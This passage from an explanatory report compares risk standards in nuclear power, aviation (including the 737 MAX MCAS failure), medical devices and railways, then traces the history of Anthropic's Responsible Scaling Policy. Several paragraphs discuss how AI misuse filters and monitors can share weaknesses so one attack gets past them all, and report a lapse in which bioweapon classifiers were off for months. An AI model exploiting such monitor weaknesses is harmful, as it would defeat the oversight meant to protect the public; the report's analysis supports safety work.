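Even a clean record could not show that reactors meet the limit. It would take about 30,000 reactor-years without a core melt to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the world has accumulated only about 20,000. So after 70 years of experience with nuclear power, regulators must still judge the most important numbers largely by the quality of the reasoning behind them. The worldwide record suggests that this reasoning has tended to be optimistic.

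### American rules since 2025

Governments can also change a standard when they want more of the activity it restricts. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to speed up licensing and to "adopt science-based radiation limits". *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) links the push to rising demand for electricity, including from AI data centers.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which ONR regards as equivalent to ALARP. The maximum doses would stay, but facilities would instead take specified precautions that became stricter as workers' potential doses approached those limits. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the commission was "just removing the ambiguity" and not lowering standards. The proposal was still awaiting a final decision in late August (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear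 regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*).

Both countries have a general limit of 1 millisievert a year for a member of the public, but a stricter Environmental Protection Agency standard holds American nuclear power plants to 0.25 millisieverts. By ONR's conversion, that dose carries a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 80,000, while the dose at ONR's lower line, 0.02 millisieverts, carries a risk of 1 in a million. Without a duty to go lower, an American plant could therefore let a neighbor's risk rise about twelvefold, from the lower of these levels to the higher, and stay within the limit. The NRC replies that its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects.

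Part of the disagreement is scientific. In *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, Pappas (2026) explains that the old duty rests on the "linear no-threshold" model, which assumes that even the smallest dose adds some risk of cancer. The model is hard to confirm or refute because researchers struggle to distinguish cancers caused by low doses of radiation from other cancers.

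The NRC is also changing its licensing process. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal from July. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), published in September, reports on proposed changes that would remove requirements the NRC considers outdated and rely more on risk estimates, for both existing and new plants. The greater reliance on risk estimates deserves particular scrutiny if those estimates tend to be optimistic.

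Other changes are already final. In October the NRC decided to let companies support a license application with evidence from demonstration reactors authorized by the Energy Department or the War Department. Applicants must still prove compliance and identify any differences from the demonstration reactor that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). In November the commission issued a rule to narrow the work of its independent committee of safety experts to new designs and other questions significant for safety. This should help the NRC meet the president's deadlines, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

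### What AI has and lacks

Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because many similar pumps have run for decades. AI developers have some advantages in testing, since they can try a misuse filter on a million requests overnight, which no one can do with a reactor. But unlike a pump, a filter faces opponents who study it for weaknesses, so it may fail far more often against a determined attacker than in a test. ONR's accident limits do not cover sabotage, which it handles under a separate set of security principles, whereas deliberate misuse is among the main risks that a limit for AI would have to cover. Developers also replace their models every few months, so the record of one model may be a poor guide to the next.

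Reactor designers can also use known physics to calculate how much heat the fuel will give off after a shutdown and how long the cooling water will last. AI researchers have no comparable theory to predict what a new model will do in an unfamiliar situation, so it is hard even to draw the branches of an event tree. Ziosi and colleagues say there is no stable scientific consensus about frontier AI because the technology is changing so quickly.

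Shared causes of failure may be a bigger problem for AI than for reactors. Suppose a developer has three safeguards that each miss one attack in ten. If they were independent, one attack in 1,000 would get past all three. But if safeguards such as a filter and a monitor are language models trained on similar data to the model they guard, an attack that gets past one may also get past the others. If 5% of attacks exploited a weakness shared by all three, at least 50 in 1,000 would succeed.

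Nuclear regulators can also refuse to license a reactor. In Britain, nobody may install or operate one without a license from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and the operator must supply a safety case that ONR finds adequate. Neither Britain nor the United States requires a comparable license to train or release a frontier AI model. An AI company that set itself a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 would also calculate its own risk and decide whether it had met the limit.

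The duty from the Edwards case would be easier to transfer to AI, because it does not depend on a precise estimate of risk. ONR lets inspectors concentrate on the size of a hazard when they know little about its probability. HSE recognises that a new technology may have no established good practice, and presumes that its operator will adopt any further safeguard unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A regulator could put the same burden on AI developers now. This would determine which safeguards they had to add, but a developer could add them all and still exceed any upper limit on risk that society might set. Someone would have to estimate the remaining risk to find out.

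## Aviation: stricter requirements for more severe failures

Nuclear regulators set most of their limits for a whole site or reactor, but aviation regulators require an airliner's manufacturer to consider each way its systems could fail, judge how bad the result would be, and make the worst failures the rarest.

### Five classes of failure

In the United States, this requirement is section 25.1309 of the airworthiness regulations, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces and last revised in August 2024. The manufacturer lists what each system does, works out what would happen if each function stopped or malfunctioned, and assigns the result to a severity class. The table follows the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the regulation.

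| Class | Typical result | May happen at most about once in |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots | 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Pilots too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10 million flight hours |
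| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 billion flight hours |

If 400 aircraft of one type each flew 3,000 hours a year, major failures at the maximum permitted rate would happen about 12 times a year across the fleet, and catastrophic ones about once in 830 years. The FAA describes a permissible catastrophic failure as one that nobody expects to occur in the whole working life of all aircraft of the type.

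In addition to the probability limit, no single fault may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault seems, with very narrow exceptions. The 2024 revision also tightened the rules on hidden faults. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which announced the change, the earlier regulations allowed an airliner on which a hidden fault and one further failure could together be catastrophic. Suppose a backup valve can jam without anyone noticing, and inspections keep the chance that it is jammed at any moment to 1 in 1,000. The main valve may then fail at most once in a million hours, so that the chance of losing both is at most 1 in a billion per hour.

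### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10% of these resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems. They concluded that Concorde's systems together should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million flight hours.

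To check this directly, someone would have had to work out the probability of every hazard and add them up, which the regulators found impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share of the total:

1 in 1 million × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour.

Like the American nuclear goals, this limit was originally based on a comparison, in this case with the industry's accident record. But a manufacturer cannot loosen it by pointing to a competitor's crashes.

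The weakest step is the assumption that an aircraft has a hundred possible catastrophic failures. If it had 1,000, each exactly at the limit of one in a billion per hour, its systems alone would cause one severe accident per million hours, the rate the British regulators expected from all causes. The FAA does not treat the figures as goals for the accident rate, and it will not accept a calculation of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It has kept the figures because aircraft designed with backups as well as these calculations have proved acceptably safe in service.

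### Why the limit depends on the hazard

Among the standards in older industries, aviation's comes closest to what AI companies attempt when they tie safeguards to capability. A reading light and a flight computer face different requirements because their failures would have different consequences. If the manufacturer gives the flight computer more control over the aircraft, its failures may be classed as more severe, and the manufacturer then needs more backups and stronger evidence of safety. The same reasoning applies to the model discussed earlier that could guide a novice through all five laboratory steps.

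Aircraft software is a closer parallel to AI than mechanical parts are. Engineers can measure how quickly a valve wears out, but a mistake in a program is present from the start, and a complex system has too many possible states to test them all. For such systems, the FAA accepts a disciplined process of specifying, checking and testing the design, and it expects more rigor where a malfunction would do more harm. AI developers could also test more rigorously where failure would do more harm, without first agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe. Specifying the design would be harder for them, because nobody can write down what each part of a neural network is supposed to do.

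Manufacturers can still use comparisons with other aircraft, but these count for less as the potential failure becomes more severe. For minor failures, the FAA regards common industry practice as good enough. For major ones, a manufacturer can often point to the good record of a similar system if it explains the differences. For a catastrophic failure of a complex system, the manufacturer must show that the two systems are closely similar and that the older design itself complies, which usually requires access to all the older aircraft's design data.

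The scale would need some changes for AI. Its top class starts at two deaths, so the same limit applies to a crash that kills two people and one that kills 300. It has no class for an engineered epidemic. The limits also apply per flight hour, so twice as much flying means twice as many permitted accidents. A limit per conversation with an AI model would have the same weakness.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

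In 2018 and 2019, two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified in 2017, killed 346 people. The MAX was an update of an older 737 with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

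According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by America's accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, even if MCAS moved the stabilizer as far as it could. The rules allow a single fault to cause a major failure but not a catastrophic one, so the classification also determined whether Boeing could rely on one sensor.

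Boeing justified the class by saying it expected pilots to see the trim wheel turning beside them, feel the control column getting heavier or notice the nose dropping, and to immediately correct the stabilizer or switch off its motor. This was consistent with FAA guidance, but the guidance had little basis. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined how the FAA certified the design. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), traces Boeing's assumption of a four-second response to instructions for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move a little over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome.

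The panel found no studies to support the four seconds. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much slower responses, even to events they expected.

Boeing tested its assumption in a simulator but made the test too easy. It moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause that movement. On a real flight, the same fault also shook the captain's control column to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

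### More authority, same class

Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. In March 2016 it decided to use MCAS at low speeds too, to improve the aircraft's behavior near a stall. A stabilizer has less effect at low speed and has to move further, so Boeing raised the maximum stabilizer movement per activation from about 0.6 degrees to about 2.5 degrees. Christopher Hart, the panel's chair, said MCAS had changed from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

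The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any version of the MCAS software after the one that covered only high speeds, although the FAA certified a version two revisions later. Boeing regarded high speed as the critical case and saw no need to update its assessment.

Boeing did reconsider the hazard. The NTSB notes that after pilots tried the expanded function in a motion simulator, Boeing left the hazard class unchanged. This assessment had the same flaw as the first, because none of Boeing's simulator tests covered the combined effect of the alerts. Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, reasoning that the crew would correct the stabilizer after each.

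On October 29, 2018, one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew fully corrected it each time until the last few, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, but they switched off the stabilizer motor after several activations and landed safely.

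Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency order that described the symptoms and told pilots to switch off the motor and leave it off. On March 10, 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 switched it off, but the aircraft was still nose-heavy and they had to keep pulling back on the column. The flight data suggest they later switched the motor back on. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

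One of the three crews had saved the aircraft, which shows that pilots could recover but not that Boeing could rely on them to do so. If a sensor failed once in 100,000 hours, pilots would have to prevent a crash in all but one of every 10,000 failures to meet the one-in-a-billion limit. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once might affect pilots' responses.

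### Why nobody corrected the class

The FAA was badly placed to notice the mistake. It had delegated review of the MCAS safety documents to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf, and the panel saw signs of undue pressure on those employees. Boeing had scattered its description of MCAS across several documents and submitted its hazard assessment too late for the FAA to influence the design. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's certification organization, and 45 worked in the FAA office that oversaw it. The panel believed more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

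Comparison with older aircraft also misled people. Boeing's engineers did not see MCAS as new, partly because a version of it already flew on a military tanker. Under the rules for updated aircraft, Boeing had to assess only what it had changed and what those changes affected. The angle sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them, so the assessment could miss the danger that a bad sensor posed to MCAS. The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process correctly, but it recommended changing the process.

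Boeing's arithmetic was questionable even where it chose a stricter class. It classed one MCAS failure as hazardous, with a limit of one in 10 million hours. To meet the limit, it multiplied the chance of the failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions, so the system itself could fail once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit. The panel thought the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing test flights, not for this calculation.

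The main remedy was to use a second sensor that the aircraft already had. Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never moves the stabilizer further than pilots can counter with the control column. The FAA's *737 MAX RTS Preliminary Summary* (2021) lists reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

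The scale was sound. If Boeing had classed the hazard as catastrophic, the ban on single faults would have ruled out the original design. But reclassifying a system when it changes does little to improve safety if the people doing it repeat an untested assumption. The FAA now advises manufacturers to update the hazard assessment as a design develops, to verify that pilots will recognize a warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time, and to consider what happens if they do not. Because the FAA still does not think anyone can calculate the probability of pilot error, a manufacturer that has made these checks may treat the pilot's response as certain.

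An AI company makes a similar assumption if it counts on a person to stop an AI agent before it does harm. It could test that assumption by giving reviewers a normal workload and not telling them when to expect trouble. Classifying the hazard is also harder for AI, because a company may not know whether its model has crossed a capability threshold. A model can also become more dangerous after its assessment, much as MCAS did, even without retraining. A company that assessed a chatbot and later let it run programs and send emails would have to assess it again with those tools switched on.

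## Medical devices and railways: at least as safe as what already exists

An aircraft manufacturer can offer an older design as evidence, but it must still meet a limit on each kind of failure. For most medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews before sale, the test is comparison with an older product. European railways also accept comparison, but on stricter terms.

### Two routes to the American market

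Before 1976, medical devices generally reached American patients without FDA review. Congress then sorted them into three classes by risk, with toothbrushes in Class I, infusion pumps in Class II, and devices that sustain life or could pose an unreasonable risk in Class III. Congress intended Class III devices to go through premarket approval, in which the maker must give "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. The law sets no numerical limit on risk. The FDA weighs the device's own probable benefits against its risks, rather than judging how closely it resembles another device.

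The alternative is the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023) sets out the test. Both devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

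This saves a company that improves the handle of a surgical clamp from having to prove again that clamps work. But the predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device, and so on back to a device sold before the 1976 law. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review the FDA requested, found that nobody had systematically assessed those original devices for safety and effectiveness. About a third of devices entered the market through 510(k) and only 1% through premarket approval, while most of the rest needed no review. When a submission involved new technology and the FDA reached a decision, it found the device equivalent 99.5% of the time.

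Some high-risk devices also used the easier route. The 1976 law let older types of Class III device go through 510(k) until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or demanded premarket approval. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a schedule for finishing the job, but 19 types were still using the exception in late 2012. From 2003 to 2007 the FDA cleared 228 Class III submissions this way, according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?*

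### The ancestry of a hip

One of the 19 types was the metal-on-metal hip, in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup. In July 2008 the FDA cleared one such hip, the ASR XL, made by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy, without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) used FDA documents to trace the comparisons behind that decision back through 95 devices and more than five decades.

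The chain began with three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Their makers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), a news report from a society of regulatory professionals. Surgeons had largely switched to John Charnley's design, which had a plastic cup. *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs* explains that the plastic tended to fail after 10 to 15 years, a particular problem for younger patients. That was a good reason to try metal again, but the old metal hips were poor evidence that it would be safe.

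The most recent predicates in the chain included DePuy's own earlier ASR cup, according to the consulting firm Innolitics's summary of the FDA's record. The ASR XL resembled earlier devices in its surface and its metal-on-metal joint. Its ball was also loosely similar in size, though larger. No earlier device had combined all three features. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate".

Long chains are also vulnerable to predicate creep, which *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes as a cycle of small technological changes over repeated clearances. Suppose reviewers cannot detect a 5% increase in a device's failure rate. If each of 20 successive devices fails 5% more often than the one before, the last fails about 2.7 times as often as the original, even though every comparison looked acceptable.

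Warnings about the ASR emerged before the FDA made its decision. A timeline in *Framing the failure of medical implants* shows that DePuy introduced the first version in 2003. By 2007, Australia's joint registry, which records how patients fare after surgery, was reporting high rates of revision (further surgery to repair or replace the implant). In September 2008, two months after the American clearance, the registry reported a high rate for the ASR XL as well. DePuy recalled it in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the five-year revision rate at about 13%, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements, and DePuy recalled the device worldwide that August.

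By then about 93,000 people had received an ASR, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. Some had a version that resurfaces the joint instead of fully replacing it, and this version also did badly. *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* cites Australian figures in which 10.9% of these implants had to be revised in another operation within five years, against 4% of other resurfacing implants. At these rates, 10,000 to 12,000 of the 93,000 people would need another operation within five years, compared with 3,000 to 4,000 if they had received typical implants.

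A comparison also exposed the ASR's problems. The registries compared its results in patients with those of all other hip implants, whereas the FDA had compared its design with those of selected similar devices. The ASR's worse results were visible in the Australian data after nine months, so Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have caught them.

### How bad is the route overall?

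The Institute of Medicine concluded that 510(k) could not become a real test of safety as long as a maker could pass by showing that its device was equivalent to any previously cleared one. It advised against spending more on the process and wanted Congress to replace it once the FDA had gathered enough information to design something better. But the Institute saw no public-health crisis and did not claim that any particular device on the market was unsafe. Years of ordinary clinical use gave some confidence in the older devices used for comparison, and the data on harm were too poor to support a firm conclusion either way.

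A later study, *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), examined 156 devices that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 44% of those had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Compared with matched controls, devices that relied on such predicates had 6.4 times the risk of a Class I recall. The uncertainty range is wide, from 3.6 to 11.4 times, and some of the difference may reflect types of device that are hazardous whatever the predicate. The study would also have missed the ASR XL, because the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DePuy ASR XL Acetabular Cup System* (2011) puts that recall in the middle category.

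*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covered 35,176 devices, 11.4% of which had a recall in one of the two more serious categories. The probability of a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher for devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls, but fewer than 1% of devices were in that group. Recalls were also slightly more common when a maker cited more predicates, and slightly less common when the newest predicate was older. The study found no discernible link between recalls and technological differences between a device and its predicate, as McCarty (2023) notes in *JAMA article says three recalls for predicate devices drives recalls*. It therefore gives more reason to worry about predicates with several ongoing recalls than about predicates that differ from the new device.

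Premarket approval does not guarantee safety either. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found that 97% of recalled devices had come through 510(k), but that a device with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of a 510(k) device. Trials before sale therefore miss many problems, although the higher hazard does not mean that the stricter review made devices worse, because the riskiest devices go through it. A team led by Maryam Mooghali at Yale examined 193 high-risk devices with premarket approval and found that most features of the devices, their trials and their reviews had no significant association with later recalls. The team concluded that regulators also need to watch devices closely after approval, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*.

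### The FDA's reforms

The FDA kept the 510(k) route after the Institute's report. Its head of devices, Jeffrey Shuren, said in 2012 that the law required the agency to accept an eligible predicate unless the FDA or a court had ordered it off the market. A device therefore remained eligible even if its maker had voluntarily withdrawn it for safety reasons. But in 2011 the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study how their patients were faring, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012), and in 2016 it began to require premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips.

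In 2018 the FDA proposed to steer makers toward newer predicates, perhaps by publishing a list of devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old. It changed its mind after receiving comments on the proposal. Age alone is a poor guide to safety, because an old implant may have decades of reassuring data while old software may lack modern protection against hackers. In 2023 the FDA instead drafted guidance asking makers to choose predicates that perform at least as well as expected, have no unresolved safety problems and have had no design-related recalls. The draft also favors predicates tested with well-established methods.

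This would rule out the worst ancestors, but it is only a recommendation, and the FDA has been slow to finalize it. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still lists it as "under construction". *Commentors ask FDA to withdraw 510(k) and thermal effects guidances* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the device maker Abbott and the industry group AdvaMed asked the agency to withdraw it and two related drafts, arguing that the drafts went beyond the law and would make reviews unpredictable. Their legal objection has some merit, since Congress chose equivalence as the test and guidance cannot replace it.

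The FDA's main goals for the 2027 fiscal year include final guidance on AI-enabled devices and a first draft of guidance on generative AI, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the approach under discussion for generative AI as "competency-based".

### The railway version

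French railway engineers use a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"). Williams and colleagues explain that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. "Globally" refers to the total risk, so a system may be worse in one respect if it is sufficiently better in others. The table shows invented figures for a metro line and a driverless replacement with doors along the platform edge.

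| Expected deaths per year | Existing line | Driverless line |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from platforms | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Collisions | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fires and evacuations | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.35 |

The new line passes, although evacuations become twice as dangerous without staff on the trains. Nobody has to decide how many deaths are acceptable in principle. Once the driverless line is running, it becomes part of the state of the art, and the designers of the next line have to match 0.35. Under a rule like 510(k), they could choose the old line as their predicate and would only have to match 0.80.

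German engineers have used an absolute principle instead. They start from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, about 2 in 10,000 a year, and allow a technical system to add no more than a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

The European Union's common safety method, which dates in its current form from 2013, accommodates both ways of thinking. Anyone who proposes a significant change to a railway lists the hazards and sets aside those that are plainly negligible. For each remaining hazard, the proposer chooses one of three ways to show that the risk is acceptable:

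- following a widely recognized code of practice that deals with the hazard
- comparing the system with a similar reference system
- estimating the risk explicitly and comparing it with a stated criterion

The EU itself has set some of the criteria for explicit estimates. If a technical function's failure could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the target is at most one failure in a billion operating hours, the same figure as for a catastrophic failure on an airliner. An independent body checks the proposer's work under every option.

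The method also restricts what can serve as a reference. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. Its functions, interfaces, and operating and environmental conditions must be similar to those of the new system. Where the new system differs, the proposer must show that it is still at least as safe, if necessary by using one of the other two options. The McKee-Farrar hip would not have qualified as a reference, because its makers had given it up over its poor record.

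### Is the reference known to be safe?

A finding that a new system is as safe as an old one is useful only if there is good evidence of how safe the old one is. For a railway signal, that evidence may come from decades of operation, but the obvious reference for an AI model is its predecessor, which may have been in use for only six months.

Six months of use can reveal a lot about common harms. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in 100,000 conversations, a developer with millions of users can find enough examples to measure the rate and check whether the next model does better. For catastrophes, a clean record is even weaker evidence of safety than it is for reactors. A model with a 10% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would still have about a 95% chance of getting through six months without one, and if its successor were judged "equally safe", the successor's risk would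 be just as uncertain.

### Is the new system truly similar?

Williams and colleagues give an example from biosecurity. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, but a laboratory that starts work on a novel pathogen introduces a new risk.

A minor update to an AI model may resemble the additional laboratory. If the update performs no better than its predecessor on tests of dangerous abilities and refuses harmful requests as reliably, comparing the two is a reasonable way to avoid repeating a full assessment. The EU's code of practice for AI developers makes a related allowance for "similarly safe" models. But suppose a new model can guide a novice through all five steps of making a pathogen, when its predecessor could manage only three. The new model might refuse as often as the old one, but it raises a different question of safety, so it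 would fail even the 510(k) test if reviewers applied it strictly.

New combinations of existing features are harder to spot. A developer might combine one model's scientific knowledge, another's freedom to run programs and a third's long memory. It could find a reassuring predecessor for each feature, as DePuy did for the ASR XL, even if no one had tested the three together.

### Can the standard only rise?

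GAMAB tends to make railways safer because the reference improves as better systems enter service. A developer that compares each AI model with the last, and tolerates small increases in risk, gets the opposite result. If it releases four models a year and each is 20% riskier than the one before, the risk after three years is almost nine times the starting level. The standard can also fall suddenly if the developer is allowed to use a less careful competitor's model as its reference.

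Keeping the reference fixed, or replacing it only with something safer, prevents gradual drift. A developer could, for example, compare every new model with its safest model of 2023. But as AI advances, new models will resemble that one less and less, until it is no longer similar enough to use as a reference. The latest model is the closest match, but comparing against it lets risk rise gradually. Railways can often avoid this dilemma because a new signal does much the same job as the old one.

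A railway company with no suitable reference system has to follow a recognized code of practice or estimate the risk explicitly. Codes of practice for the most dangerous AI abilities are still new and have little record of preventing harm. For a model with substantially new abilities, that leaves estimating the risk explicitly and deciding how much risk is acceptable.

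## Anthropic's policy: safeguards tied to capability thresholds

Anthropic expected to build models so unlike earlier ones that no existing system could serve as a reference for their safety. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out what safeguards a model would need if it reached certain abilities. It has since revised the policy eight times. The early versions committed Anthropic to an absolute standard, but since February 2026 the policy's strictest requirements have depended partly on what competitors do.

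### If-then commitments and biosafety levels

The policy is based on if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, explained the idea in a 2024 essay. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that customers cannot easily get that help from it. People who disagree about when or whether such a model will arrive can still agree on what should happen if it does. Developers also avoid putting heavy safeguards on models that don't need them.

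Anthropic modeled the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in version 1.0 on the biosafety levels used in American laboratories. Laboratories work at one of four levels, depending on the germs they handle. Level 1 is for microbes that rarely harm healthy adults and requires little beyond ordinary good practice. At level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, staff typically wear sealed suits with their own air supply. ASL-1 was for systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the day. ASL-3 was for models that would make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did. Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later. If a model reached a level before the safeguards for that level were ready, the company would pause.

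An AI developer has to train a model to find out what it can do, whereas a laboratory usually knows which virus it is about to receive. Anthropic therefore promised to test its models at least every three months, and to design tests that would give warning while a model was still well short of dangerous capabilities. It set this margin at a factor of six in "effective compute", which combines computing power with gains in efficiency.

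The company did not fully keep these promises. Anthropic (2026) reports that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late, left basic prompting techniques out of some tests, and in one domain had no tests designed to provide the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024, version 2.0 extended the testing interval to six months and replaced the margin with informal estimates of future progress. Anthropic had reasons for both changes, since hurrying made the tests worse and nobody could calculate the margin with confidence. Still, Anthropic could change its own testing schedule after missing a deadline, which a nuclear operator could not do with its inspections.

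### An absolute standard without a number

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". For weapons, it compared what an attacker could do with the model to what the same attacker could do with the online resources of 2023. Because the baseline was fixed, this was an absolute standard, but Anthropic did not say how much risk was acceptable.

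The threshold that mattered first concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross it if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The policy then set out several steps:

- Anthropic tests the model and tries to show that it is well below the threshold. If it cannot, it acts as though the model has crossed it.
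- It then applies the ASL-3 safeguards. These include several layers of defense against misuse, tests by people who try to get past them, and enough security to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the weights. Anthropic expected the security work to occupy 5% to 10% of its employees.
- If the safeguards are not ready, it uses temporary measures that give the same assurance. If it has none, it withdraws the model and offers a weaker one, or deletes the weights if the problem is security.
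- Until its security is good enough, it pauses the training of any model at least as capable.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the company had met each requirement.

### Claude Opus 4 and the first real test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, with the ASL-3 safeguards in place. It had not determined whether the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models.

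The rule put the burden of proof on the company, as the Edwards case did for mine owners. The company had to show that its model did not need stronger safeguards. Waiting for proof that the model was dangerous might have taken a long time. Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement of version 3.0 that it supported an extensive laboratory trial of whether models help people with biology. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

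Anthropic counts the episode as a success. By its own account, the need to comply drove it to build, at reasonable cost, more accurate classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The safeguards are real, and some other companies have since adopted similar classifiers against biological weapons.

The safeguards were ready in time, so Anthropic never had to choose between pausing and breaking its promise. It had also relaxed some of the requirements shortly beforehand. Version 2.1, from March 31, dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time its models reached the level below. Version 2.2, which took effect eight days before the release, narrowed the security standard. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered, but now it excluded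 any insider who had access to the systems that process the weights, or who could request it. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger from biological weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic was deciding its own requirements a week before it had to meet them.

Anthropic also had difficulty keeping its safeguards on. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a lapse the company disclosed in August 2026, in which its bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

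### The competitor clause before 2026

According to GovAI, even version 1.0 of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a situation in which "a clearly bad actor" was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and in which AI could help to stop it.

Version 2.0 greatly broadened the exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

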